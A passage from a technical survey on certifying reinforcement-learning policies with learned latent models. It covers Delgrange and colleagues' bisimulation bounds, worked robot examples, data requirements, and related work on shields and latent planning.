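The method is meant for checking a policy after training. It measures the model's error by running the simplified policy in the real environment. In each state that the policy visits, one compares the true probabilities of the next latent state with those in the model and takes the largest difference over all sets of latent states. The average of these differences is the loss L. With a discount factor γ, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the bisimulation distance between a state and its latent state is on average at most

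γL / (1 − γ).

The average is over the states in proportion to how often the policy visits them. For two particular states s and t with the same latent state, the bound on their distance is much larger:

γL / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in s.

The two bounds can differ widely, as the example of the laden robot shows. Suppose the robot is always careful and starts again in the corridor, without a parcel, one step after it reaches the pit or the dock. It spends about 3.3% of its time on the ledge with a parcel and about the same without one. If the latent model uses the unladen robot's fall probability for both ledge states, it is wrong by 0.1 in the laden state and right everywhere else, so L is about 0.0033. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the average distance is small, at 0.03. The second bound, applied to the two ledge states, is about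 1.8. Since no distance can exceed 1, it gives no information about the only state where the model is wrong.

Both bounds also apply only to a single policy. A robot that is always careful never produces data about going fast, so the loss would be the same even if the model had the wrong probabilities for every fast step. A shield has to evaluate actions that the agent hasn't taken yet, so it can't rely on these bounds. Delgrange and colleagues also distinguish shielding, which is about safe exploration, from their own goal of verifying a policy that another method has already learned.

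The proof assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy the agent keeps returning to every state. Delgrange and colleagues note that tasks with repeated episodes meet this condition. The guarantee applies to discounted probabilities, and the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

L is also hard to measure because the true transition probabilities are unknown. The paper replaces it with a larger quantity that can be estimated from a run, namely the average probability that the model gave to everything other than what happened next. This is small only if the model can nearly always predict the next latent state. For the original robot, always careful and restarting as before, the exact four-state model has a true loss of 0, but the measurable loss is about 0.40 because the outcome of a careful step is uncertain. With γ = 0.9, the resulting bound is 3.6. A perfect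 abstraction can therefore fail this test in an environment with much randomness. Even where the test is informative, it needs a lot of data. With γ = 0.99, the paper's formula requires about 215 million steps to estimate the bound to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

In place of this quantity, training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a different measure of the difference between distributions that is easier to optimise. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that this substitution loses the theoretical guarantee but found that it worked well in practice. They also had to prevent the network from leaving latent states unused. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, training with uniformly chosen data ended with only two latent states in use. They solved this by choosing poorly represented data more often. They report that the simplified policies eventually performed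 as well as the originals on five standard control tasks.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) replaces the autoencoder with one whose training objective is closer to the quantity in the bounds. The new autoencoder produces simplified policies up to ten times faster and needs less tuning. *Deep SPI* (2025) addresses the related problem of safe policy improvement, where "safe" usually means that a new policy performs no worse than the old one.

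Some methods use latent models as shields. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) use the agent's learned model to generate possible futures, and the agent avoids those the model classes as unsafe. They report that agents complied better with their safety specifications in experiments. But however many futures are generated, they measure risk only in the learned model, and the gap between that model and the environment remains unknown. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note the same limitation in a 2025 shield by Daniel Bethell and colleagues based on learned latent representations, observing that shields on learned dynamics generally have no guarantee for a finite number of samples.

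More recent work on latent models has focused on planning. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains a compact representation of camera images in which states that behave alike lie close together. Its latent space is ten times smaller than that of an earlier model, DINO-WM, so planning takes less computation. The paper bounds how much the expected cost of a fixed policy can differ between two starting images, and the bound grows with the number of steps. It assumes that the trained network preserves the bisimulation distance to within some ε. A safety certificate would first require establishing ε for that network, including for images outside its training data.
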